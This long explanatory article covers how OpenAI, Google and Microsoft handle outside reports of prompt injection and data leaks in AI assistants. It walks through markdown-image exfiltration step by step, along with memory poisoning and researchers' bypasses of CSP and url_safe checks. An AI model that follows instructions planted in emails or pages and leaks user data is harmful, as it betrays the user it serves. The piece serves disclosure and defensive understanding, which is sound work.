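# How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft Handle Outside Reports of Prompt Injection and Data Leaks in AI Assistants

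## How can an AI assistant be made to leak data, and what happens when someone reports it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot use a large language model, a system that generates text, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Users can connect these assistants to their mailboxes, calendars and files, and many assistants also fetch web pages. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger can plant text in an email, document or web page that makes an assistant leak the user's private data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed cases in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT in April 2023, Google's Bard (now Gemini) in November 2023 and Microsoft Copilot in August 2024.

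A researcher who finds such a leak usually reports it to the vendor. The vendor then has to decide whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability, how serious it is, whether to fix it, whether to give it a public identifier and whether to pay the finder.

These leaks rely on prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The attacker can type the instructions to the assistant (direct prompt injection) or put them in material that the assistant reads for someone else (indirect prompt injection). In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) describes ways to hide such instructions from the user, such as white text on a white background, and notes that even a plain text file can carry them. Microsoft also says indirect injection is one of the most common techniques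 in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from what it reads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a program pastes what a visitor types into a web form straight into a command, the visitor can slip in a command of their own. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that language models allow no such fix. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the application joins the request and the page into one input, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it,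 with no separate channel for commands. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

Developers put a label in front of each stretch of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user or an outside tool such as a web browser, and they train the model to give outside text less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work. They put different labels on identical passages of web text and trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the model text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. In one model, the style outweighed the label, and the classifier put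 the probability that the text was from a user at 87.6 percent.

In 1,000 attempts to steal data through an agent (an assistant that acts by using tools), attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the same confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. This correlation could have other causes, but when Ye and colleagues reworded one type of attack to remove the imitated style while keeping its argument, its success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

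Most models resist crude attacks. Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page telling the model to upload a secret file. A plain version of the command worked at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one, where it worked 26 percent of the time. Versions that imitated a more trusted kind of text worked 56 to 70 percent of the time. A vendor that trains a model to ignore familiar attacks may therefore still know little about how it will handle new ones.

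Microsoft's Spotlighting method marks outside text by adding special characters around or between the words, or by encoding the whole passage. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defense, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a "hard security boundary." *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even an agent that never obeyed outside text could still copy a false detail from it into an action.

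### Three conditions, and one leak step by step

An AI assistant can be made to leak data when it meets three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can write, and it can send information out. The attacker can then plant instructions in that text to make the assistant find the data and send it, with no need for a stolen password or malicious software. An attempt may still fail, since the model may ignore the instructions. Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of leak, but an assistant that cannot read mail or web pages is not much use, so vendors usually block the ways it can send data out. Willison found that they had promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list.

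AI assistants often leak data through images. Suppose Dana's assistant can read her mail and calendar, and its app displays images from any website.

1. A stranger emails Dana an offer of office plants. Under the offer, in white letters on white, is an instruction for AI assistants: look up the reader's next meeting and add a picture to the summary, with the meeting's title at the end of the picture's web address.
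2. Dana asks the assistant to summarize her morning's mail. The app combines her request and the text of the emails into one input.
3. The model writes the summary. If it follows the planted instruction, it also finds the next meeting, "Budget review," and adds an image link in Markdown, a simple notation that chat apps turn into headings, links and pictures. The address in the link is the name of the stranger's server followed by "budget-review."
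4. The app displays the answer. To show the picture, Dana's browser requests it from the stranger's server, and the request includes the full address.
5. The stranger opens the server's log, a routine record of requests, and finds a new line containing "budget-review."

If the server sends back a transparent dot, Dana sees an ordinary summary. This attack is called markdown-image exfiltration, where exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. The browser and the server have both worked normally. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, and that an image can load in the background without the user noticing. The address in Dana's case contains only a meeting title, but it could as easily contain a line from a contract. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces this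 route from email to server log in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

An assistant can still leak data after the image route is closed. Microsoft lists other routes, including links that the user clicks, tools that can write to a public place such as an open code repository, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns one bit at a time by observing whether the assistant used a tool.

### Memory, clicks and victims

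The planted email affects only conversations in which the assistant reads it, unless the assistant saves its instructions to memory. Many assistants keep notes about a user, such as a job title or a preference for short answers, and the app adds them to the input of later conversations. If the stranger's text gets the assistant to save a note that every summary should end with a certain picture, the instruction remains after Dana deletes the email. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an example from August 2026, in which the data-security company Varonis combined malicious links with lasting memory poisoning to extract data from Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Attackers can also target the notes themselves, as Willison observes of Anthropic's assistant, Claude,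 in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

Dana's leak was a zero-click attack, which needs no action by the victim beyond normal use, such as asking for a summary. If the model had written an ordinary link, which differs in Markdown by a single exclamation mark, the title would have left only when she clicked on it, and the attack would have been one-click. Some cases fall between the two. In May 2026, Willison described a leak in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent a message to the user's own inbox, and the data left when the user opened it. Researchers are still finding zero-click attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, collectively called ReLeak, on December 5, 2026.

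In each of these attacks one person harms another. A user who jailbreaks an assistant, coaxing it into breaking its own rules (for instance, by using crude language), usually affects nobody else's session. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives this as one reason Google left jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty in 2023, a program that pays outsiders for reports that meet published rules. Much direct prompt injection also harms nobody else, since a user who tricks an assistant into revealing their own calendar gains nothing. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) likewise excludes jailbreaks but accepts attacks in which outside text hijacks a victim's agent. Under Google's later rules, the top AI reward of $20,000 is for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek.

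### From report to publication

Most researchers who find a leak follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google pays only if researchers give it reasonable notice, though Brown and Jaycox add that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that the company does not try to control what researchers disclose. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues for adapting the practice to machine learning, because many complaints about models, such as biased output, do not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability. A leak of private mail to a stranger fits that definition much more easily.

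The vendor triages a report by reproducing it, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, rating it and choosing what to do. Microsoft describes its stages in *What to expect when reporting vulnerabilities to Microsoft*. If a researcher reported Dana's leak to Microsoft, the company would want the product's name, step-by-step instructions, a working demonstration and an account of the harm. In its *Report an issue and submission guidelines*, Microsoft promises a reply within one business day. Staff then check, typically within two business days, whether the report describes a security vulnerability. If they think it does, they open a numbered case, appoint a case manager and try to reproduce the flaw, which can take up to two weeks.

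A reported leak is harder to reproduce than a bug in ordinary software, which usually responds the same way to the same input. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the application usually picks among them at random, so the same email may cause a leak on one run and produce a harmless summary on the next. The vendor may also have retuned the model since the researcher's test. Brown and Jaycox write that even a clear report with a screen recording is sometimes not enough. When Google's staff cannot reproduce the behavior, they do not know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

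A leak that occurs only some of the time is hard to reproduce. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 percent, a hundred tries will all fail about 37 percent of the time, and a tester needs roughly 300 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the leak at least once. But an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand people would get data from about ten of them if the assistant summarizes it once for each person.

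OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of third-party prompt injection and data leaks only if the behavior can be reproduced at least half the time. This threshold makes reports practical to check, but it could exclude an attack that works once in a hundred tries and is still well worth an attacker's effort.

After reproducing a flaw, the vendor has to judge it. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as a leak or an action the user did not intend. Planted text that only made a summary more flattering would presumably not qualify. Microsoft sends cases it rates important or critical to its engineers and closes those it rates low or moderate, along with behavior it considers to be by design. The researcher's online portal shows "Complete" for both closed and repaired cases, so the researcher cannot tell from the status alone whether Microsoft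 fixed anything. At Google, about one in six of the more than 140 generative-AI reports from the program's first year led a product team to make a change, which Brown and Jaycox describe as similar to the rate in the company's wider bounty program.

The repair usually takes the longest. These assistants run largely on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can often make a server-side fix, which doesn't require customers to install anything.

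A report can describe a real flaw and still earn no payment. At Microsoft, a bounty team reviews each case for an award after other staff have finished assessing it. Willison recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid nothing, saying it had already found the flaw itself. A harmful problem can also be out of scope, meaning outside what a program accepts or pays for. Google excluded jailbreaks, for example, though it acknowledged that they do real damage and continued to work against them. At OpenAI, staff may move a report between the safety program and a separate security program, which have different criteria.

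Assigning a CVE, the public identifier for a single vulnerability, is a separate decision made by an authorized body, which may be the vendor. In *How to Report Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a researcher describes sending Microsoft two reports. Microsoft fixed both flaws but issued a CVE only for the second. The researcher didn't know why, but guessed that the first flaw might have exposed no content or affected only certain configurations. Microsoft applies the same process to all vulnerability reports, so a flaw in Copilot can also be fixed without receiving a CVE. Once a fix is out, Microsoft tells the researcher, who is then free to publish, and adds the researcher's name to a public acknowledgements page.

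## What do the vendors' written rules count as a vulnerability?

In their published rules, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all now ask outside researchers to report planted text that makes an AI assistant leak a user's data. The rules differ on how much the victim must do, how private the data must be and how often the attack must work, so a researcher could earn $30,000 from one vendor and nothing from another for reporting the same email attack.

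### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft rates AI flaws with a bug bar, a published table that assigns severity levels to types of vulnerability. In the current table, a prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction by that user. If the attack needs one or more clicks, it is important. An injection that only influences what the assistant writes is rated lower than both.

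None of these ratings depends on how private the data is. Taken literally, the table gives a meeting title the same rating as a contract if the attacker got it by prompt injection. Elsewhere in the table, Microsoft does consider privacy, rating a flaw that reveals what another user typed to the model as important if the text is confidential but low if it is general or public. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so staff don't have to apply it literally.

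Microsoft introduced the table in August 2023 with *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. It then used the term "command injection" instead of "prompt injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not a flaw in itself. Text in an email would count if it made the model do a completely different task, but not if it was merely irrelevant. The term also covered instructions hidden in images. Microsoft rated a vulnerability as more severe if the altered response reached people other than the attacker or affected decisions about them.

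Microsoft has since adopted the usual name, and severity now depends mainly on what the attacker gains and how little the victim has to do. Suppose a planted email makes Dana's assistant write a limerick instead of a summary. In 2023, the fact that Dana saw the limerick would have been a reason to rate the flaw higher, but the flaw belongs in the bottom row of the current table because the attacker influenced the output without obtaining anything.

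Microsoft also changed its position on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In 2023 it listed extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. It now says that extracting one is not a vulnerability. Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepts such reports only if the prompt contains sensitive information. Microsoft's change makes little difference to a user like Dana, since a system prompt normally contains the developer's text and not her mail.

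### Which flaws Microsoft pays for

Microsoft launched its AI bounty in October 2023. In November 2024 it raised the awards and, a week later, removed the program's own list of eligible flaws, referring researchers to the bug bar instead. Under the revised rules, Microsoft paid only for critical and important flaws in its consumer Copilot products and Bing's generative search. It paid $12,000 to $30,000 for a critical prompt injection and $4,000 to $12,000 for an important one, depending on the quality of the report.

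Several kinds of report typically earned nothing, whatever their technical merit:

- prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or produces content that only the attacker sees
- attacks that require extensive or unlikely actions by the user
- flaws that Microsoft addresses by changing its documentation and not the product
- flaws that are already public or that Microsoft already knows about
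- patterns of vulnerability for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations"

Researchers can't easily plan around the exclusion for broad mitigations, because they can't see which patterns Microsoft is working on. Markdown-image exfiltration is an obvious candidate for the exclusion, since researchers have reported it in one product after another. Microsoft could rate a new image leak critical, fix it and still decline to pay. The exclusion plausibly exists because Microsoft would learn little by paying for each new example when its engineers are already building one fix for a whole class of leaks.

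In 2026, Microsoft had a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. It was open from February 17 to March 18 to participants in a hacking event called Zero Day Quest. Awards for prompt injection were much lower than in the consumer program, at $2,000 to $8,000 for a critical flaw and $1,250 to $4,000 for an important one. The same award table offered up to $20,000 for SQL injection.

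The exclusions were mostly the same, though Microsoft now worded the main one as prompt injection with no security impact on users other than the attacker. It also excluded attacks that aim to leak the system prompt and flaws in agents that users had built insecurely. A report that fell outside the event's rules could still qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy.

### Google's move from "abuse" to a separate AI program

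Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports that October. It accepted prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account or belongings. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Dana's leak doesn't fit either description well, because it copies a meeting title and changes nothing. A researcher reporting it would probably have had to rely on a general clause that accepted any other valid security or abuse issue.

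Google handled these reports in a program for "abuse risks," which are ways to misuse a feature that works as designed, such as flooding Google Maps with fake reviews. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in the feature and has to be limited by adding protections around it. The second description fits an assistant that reads email from strangers, but it fits a leak through images less well because that flaw is easier to remove.

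Google's abuse program based payments on the probability and impact of an attack. A researcher could get up to $13,337 if both were high, $1,337 if both were medium, and only a credit in Google's hall of fame if both were low. Google judged impact by the harm and the number of users at risk, and probability by what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. Google did not mention how often a model follows the planted text, though it reserved the right to pay less for flaws that need unusual user interaction.

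On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI reports into a separate program. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented it as a single set of rules that would clarify what was in scope. Parsons and Bennett, writing for Google, conceded that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" (quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

Theft of sensitive data is one of the new program's eight categories. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's example is a planted prompt that makes the assistant summarize a victim's whole mailbox and send the summary to the attacker. Dana's case is the same except for the amount of data.

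Google's rewards depend on the category and the product. For theft of sensitive data, Google pays up to $15,000 in its flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in the rest, according to SecurityWeek. The $20,000 reward for changing a victim's account or data covers what Google calls "rogue actions," such as an injection that unlocks a door through Google Home. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise a single payment to $30,000. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* lists Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications among the flagship products.

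Google thus values a leak from Gemini at three-quarters of a rogue action, while Microsoft puts data theft and privileged actions in the same row of its bug bar. Ranking rogue actions above leaks is defensible where an injection can open someone's front door, but harder to defend where medical or legal mail is leaked, because nobody can undo the leak.

Another category, context manipulation, pays up to $5,000, according to Particle News. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* defines it as persistent manipulation of an AI environment "without significant user interaction." This could cover a planted memory, but the reward is a third of that for a leak. A researcher who finds that a planted memory also sends data out would do better to report the leak. Google has promised that one panel will check both its abuse and security reward tables and pay the highest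 reward.

Google still excludes jailbreaks. Direct prompt injection also fits Google's rules poorly because it usually has no victim. Google directs complaints about harmful or false content to the product's feedback button. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records the user's context and the model's version, which safety staff need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

Google's spending on these reports has grown. Brown and Jaycox put the total for generative-AI reports at more than $50,000 in December 2024. Ten months later, Kotsovinos and Flynn reported over $430,000 for AI-related issues, though the two totals may not cover the same things.

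### OpenAI's two programs

OpenAI has run a security bounty on the platform Bugcrowd since 2023. From the start it excluded "model safety issues," such as jailbreaks, on the grounds that they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," as TechTarget reported at the launch. Fixing them often takes substantial research, so OpenAI asked people to report them on a separate form to the staff who improve the model. The program's Bugcrowd page also excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses, unless they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope product.

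These rules don't clearly include or exclude a markdown-image leak. The image link is part of a response, which suggests exclusion, but the stranger's server log is direct evidence of a security impact, so the exception ought to apply. OpenAI's later definition of a technical vulnerability also supports including it. The definition, in its policy on CVEs (OpenAI, 2025), covers flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality of data, and a leaked meeting title is a small breach of confidentiality. Still, a researcher in 2023 or 2024 could not be sure how OpenAI's staff would read the rules.

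On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The first item on its list is third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration. To qualify, the attacker's text must hijack a victim's agent in at least half of all tries and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The category covers OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products.

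To earn the top reward of $7,500, a researcher must report a consistently reproducible, high-severity problem and recommend clear steps to address it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI will also consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." OpenAI used a similar test to keep model behavior out of its security bounty, but a problem in the model's behavior can now pass.

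Staff may move a report from one program to the other, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. A researcher who gains access to data beyond their authorized permissions should go to the security program. That instruction seems written for ordinary access-control bugs, such as a page that displays another customer's chats. In an injection leak, the assistant uses permissions that Dana gave it, but the attacker benefits from them, so the report could plausibly go to either program.

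TheQualifying program can make a large difference to the payment. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the top security reward, for exceptional critical findings, would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the ordinary rewards too. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, four times the safety program's maximum. The $172,000 is for an exceptional finding with every bonus. OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker can exploit it.

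### One email under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher recreates Dana's leak with test accounts at all three vendors. After the planted email arrives, the test user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. In 4 of 10 tries, the title of the next meeting reaches the researcher's server. The report is well written, and nobody has reported the flaw before.

| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
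| Closest category | Prompt injection | Sensitive data exfiltration | Third-party prompt injection (safety program) |
| Success in 4 of 10 tries | No stated minimum rate | No stated minimum in the earlier rules | Below the 50 percent minimum |
| User asks for a summary | May decide between critical and important | Ordinary use, so probably no obstacle | No stated condition |
| Data is a meeting title | Any data of another user counts | May not be "sensitive" | May not be "sensitive" |
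| Likely result | A vulnerability, worth up to $12,000 or $30,000 in consumer Copilot | Probably accepted, worth up to $15,000 in Gemini before bonuses | Outside the safety program, though the security program might take it |

At Microsoft, the severity rating and the award depend on whether asking for a summary counts as "user interaction." Dana does type a request, and nothing would happen without it. If that counts as interaction, the flaw is rated important and a high-quality report earns $12,000. But Microsoft gives "zero click" as its example of no interaction, and Dana never clicks on or opens anything from the stranger. If her request doesn't count, the flaw is rated critical and the same report earns $30,000.

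The second reading makes more sense of the table. Most assistants do nothing until someone asks, so if an ordinary request counted as interaction, the critical row would cover little more than agents that run on a schedule or start work when a message arrives. Microsoft also gave a critical rating to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that likewise required the user to ask a question. Still, the bug bar has no explicit rule on this, and staff could decide differently in another case.

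If the assistant had written an ordinary link and Dana had to click on it, Microsoft would clearly rate the flaw as important. Google's earlier rules would have reduced the payment only if the attack needed unusual interaction, and clicking a link in one's own summary is hardly unusual. OpenAI's category has no condition about clicks, so whether the leak qualified would depend on its success rate.

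The meeting title could be a problem at Google and OpenAI, because both specify sensitive data. "Oncology follow-up" is a much stronger example of sensitive data than "Budget review", which is a weak one, although the attack is identical. The researcher can avoid the problem by putting a fictitious medical appointment in the test calendar, or by showing that the same link can carry a sentence from a private email.

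The success rate is harder to deal with because ten tries are too few to show which side of 50 percent an attack is on. An attack with a true success rate of 50 percent will succeed four times or fewer in about 38 percent of ten-try tests. One with a true rate of 40 percent will succeed at least five times in about 37 percent of them, so a researcher who reran the test would have that chance of reaching the threshold without changing the attack. With a hundred tries, the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

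### The reasons for the limits, and the objection that attackers can retry

The vendors base their rules partly on what they can fix. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google has trouble telling whether two jailbreaks are the same, which is a problem because its program pays only the first person to report a flaw. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and eliminating them all may be impossible.

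Both difficulties also apply to prompt injection, since anyone can reword an instruction. A vendor can get around them by treating the route through which data leaves as the bug. If a thousand differently worded emails all leak data through an image link, the vendor can fix them all by stopping the app from loading images from unknown sites. This gives the vendor a discrete flaw to fix and a way to recognize duplicate reports. It does not help when an injection makes an agent misuse a tool it needs, such as sending mail, because the vendor cannot simply block that tool.

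Another reason for a minimum success rate is staff time, since it lets a vendor reject a doubtful report after a handful of tries. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its bounty for open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had complained in March about AI-generated reports of nonexistent bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause did not apply to the AI program, but the same tools can produce reports about Gemini.

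The objection to a minimum success rate is that attackers can retry. If each planted email has an independent 40 percent chance of working, two emails give the attacker a 64 percent chance of at least one success, and five give 92 percent. Even at 10 percent per email, the attacker has better than even odds by the seventh. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an email that has failed once will probably fail again. But the attacker can change the wording or write to someone else in the same company.

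This makes the 50 percent line look arbitrary as a measure of danger. OpenAI's announcement does not define what counts as a single try, so a researcher might even submit two emails as one attack and claim the 64 percent.

Retrying is risky for an attacker because each extra email is another chance for a filter or an alert employee to catch the attack. Google's earlier rules rightly counted the risk of discovery as part of an attack's probability. For a leak like Dana's, that risk is small because the instruction is invisible and the summary looks normal. The better defense of OpenAI's rule is that it governs which reports the safety program accepts. OpenAI can still fix a leak that works 40 percent of the time, and may well want to.

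A vendor can also check an unreliable attack without reproducing it. Microsoft asks researchers for the conversation ID, a code that identifies the chat in which the flaw appeared, which presumably lets staff look up the response that leaked data. Google had no complete equivalent in December 2024, when Brown and Jaycox wrote that it would explore ways to collect the necessary metadata while protecting users' privacy.

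## How did the three vendors answer reports of data leaking through markdown images?

Microsoft and Google each fixed the image leak in their chatbots within ten weeks of a researcher's report in 2023. OpenAI at first refused to change anything, then released a partial fix in December 2023 and was still describing improvements in January 2026. Much of this timeline comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported the flaw to all three companies and published their replies on his blog, Embrace The Red.

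### The first replies

In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger credits Roman Samoilenko with finding markdown-image exfiltration in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, a few days before Rehberger found it independently. Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on April 8, because Bing Chat, a forerunner of Copilot, also had it, and to OpenAI on April 9.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes the demonstration Rehberger gave Microsoft. A comment or advertisement on a web page took control of the chatbot when the user started asking about the page. After two more turns of conversation, Bing Chat wrote an image link whose address carried a summary of about 200 characters and a secret from further down the page. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told Rehberger on June 15 that it had put a fix in place. A later Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New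 Paper*, dates the fix to May. Microsoft may have changed the site in May and told him in June.

OpenAI had no bug bounty when Rehberger wrote, so he emailed the company. He argued that strangers would be able to exploit the leak remotely through plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch web pages and use other companies' services. Without plugins, a stranger's text would usually reach ChatGPT only if the user pasted it in. OpenAI replied that displaying markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes. It marked the report "won't fix," according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

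That September, Rehberger found a way to leak far more than an image address can hold. His planted text told ChatGPT to have a plugin write up the whole conversation. The plugin stored the result online, and ChatGPT leaked the link to it through an image. In one test, the plugin produced a video with the conversation in its subtitles. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of his findings on September 23 and received only an automated response. He rated the flaw roughly "High" on CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 score for vulnerabilities, in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

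Anthropic, which had the same flaw in Claude, closed his report after two weeks, on July 26, 2023. Claude's app stopped loading markdown images automatically and showed a "Show Image" button instead, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

Google received its first report on August 30, 2023, about a developer tool in its Vertex AI service. It rated the impact high but the likelihood low. Rehberger thought the rating made sense because the tool could not yet fetch outside content and a user would have to paste in the hostile text (Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*).

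Bard was more exposed because Google had just connected it to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive, which let a stranger plant text by sharing a document. Rehberger reported an image leak in Bard on September 19. He asked about progress on October 19 because he wanted to show the attack at a conference, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw, so the fix took at most 30 days.

### What a content security policy blocks

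Microsoft's fix relied at least partly on a content security policy (CSP), a list sent with a web page of the sites from which the browser may load images and other content. Before requesting an image, the browser checks whether the host name in the image's address is on the list. If it isn't, the browser doesn't send the request. In Dana's case, the stranger's server would not be on the list, so her meeting title could not leak through the image.

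Rehberger found four Bing hosts on Bing Chat's new list, which let the chatbot keep showing pictures that users had asked it to create. His earlier attacks no longer worked, though he noted that Microsoft might have made other changes he couldn't see.

When the browser checks for an approved host, it ignores the rest of the address. An outsider who can read the requests that reach an approved host can therefore collect data there. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes such an attack. Bard already had a CSP, which allowed images from any google.com or googleusercontent.com address. But anyone can run a small program at a google.com address with Google Apps Script, a service for automating Google's office software. Rehberger wrote a program that copied any data in the address into his own Google Doc. When a victim brought Rehberger's planted document into a Bard chat, the browser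 sent the opening words of the conversation to the program's address, which the CSP allowed.

Google left the CSP as it was, and Bard continued to display images. Rehberger guessed that Google had begun filtering out image addresses with data in them.

A CSP for images also doesn't stop a user from clicking a link or affect requests that the vendor's own servers make for an agent. It protects only the pages served with it. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* recounts how Microsoft had to fix a variant of the leak separately in that product. EchoLeak later used images against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

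### Two reports that Google and Microsoft turned down in 2025

By 2025 Google had a stricter rule for Gemini, Bard's successor. The app does not display images hosted elsewhere, which removes the zero-click route, but it still displays links. The software-security company Checkmarx reported on October 5, 2025 that an attacker could put private data in a link and wait for the user to click. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and wrote that the flaw was not severe enough to track as a security bug. In *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Checkmarx calls this answer acceptable but wants Google to warn users. Google removes links to sites it knows are malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain.

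Checkmarx also reported a zero-click image leak in Copilot Chat to Microsoft. In the demonstration, the assistant read a hostile web page and sent a secret key from a developer's working environment to an outside server. Microsoft closed the report without a fix on November 4, 2025, after 20 days. It said the attack needed several unusual user actions, did not reproduce reliably and triggered warnings. It also said users are expected to review and trust the code they run, which suggests it was judging Copilot Chat as a programming tool.

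Checkmarx disputes this. It says the victim doesn't have to do anything once the assistant has read the page, but admits that getting the assistant to read it can be complex. The two descriptions are compatible if Microsoft counted the steps before the assistant read the page and Checkmarx counted only the steps after. Microsoft had accepted the report of the Bing Chat leak in 2023, when an ordinary comment on a page the user was already reading was enough to start the attack.

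### OpenAI's link check and the ways around it

OpenAI's first fix appeared in December 2023, a day after Rehberger demonstrated the leak live with a volunteer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains that when ChatGPT's answer contained an image, the web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI service named url_safe. The app loaded the image only if the service classified the address as safe.

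Such a check can be more selective than a CSP, accepting one address and rejecting another on the same site. OpenAI could also watch the checks for signs of an attack. But anyone who inspects the page can read its CSP, while OpenAI did not publish the rules behind url_safe. When Rehberger attached an email address to an image link, his server received nothing. He then tried 36 plain image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them loaded. He couldn't tell why the check accepted the image for "a" but rejected the one for "d." He used two of the addresses that worked to leak the word "hi."

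Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and would have preferred OpenAI to block all images from outside sites. The iPhone app did not have the check, because each app had to request the check itself. OpenAI did not add it to the iOS and macOS apps until September 2024, after Rehberger had used the gap in an attack involving planted memories.

A month later he reported ways around the check. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* lists three things an attacker needs: a site that url_safe approves, a way to send data to that site in an ordinary web request, and a way to read what arrived. url_safe approved GitHub, the code-hosting site, but an attacker couldn't read what arrived there because only GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can read its logs. Microsoft's storage service at windows.net met all three conditions, since anyone can rent space there and read the log of incoming requests. An attacker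 could therefore use it much as Rehberger had used Apps Script against Bard.

The security company Tenable found another way to leak data and reported it on December 10, 2024. OpenAI's url_safe check always approved bing.com addresses. Bing gives each search result a fixed bing.com link that forwards the visitor to the real site, so Tenable got its test pages into Bing's results and used their links. A browser enforcing a CSP would have checked the destination too, but url_safe approved the link based only on its first address.

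OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report the same day. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, OpenAI added another person to the conversation on January 3, 2025, but gave no substantive answer to six requests for an update, the last on March 4. Tenable then published the flaw as unresolved, with a rating of Medium.

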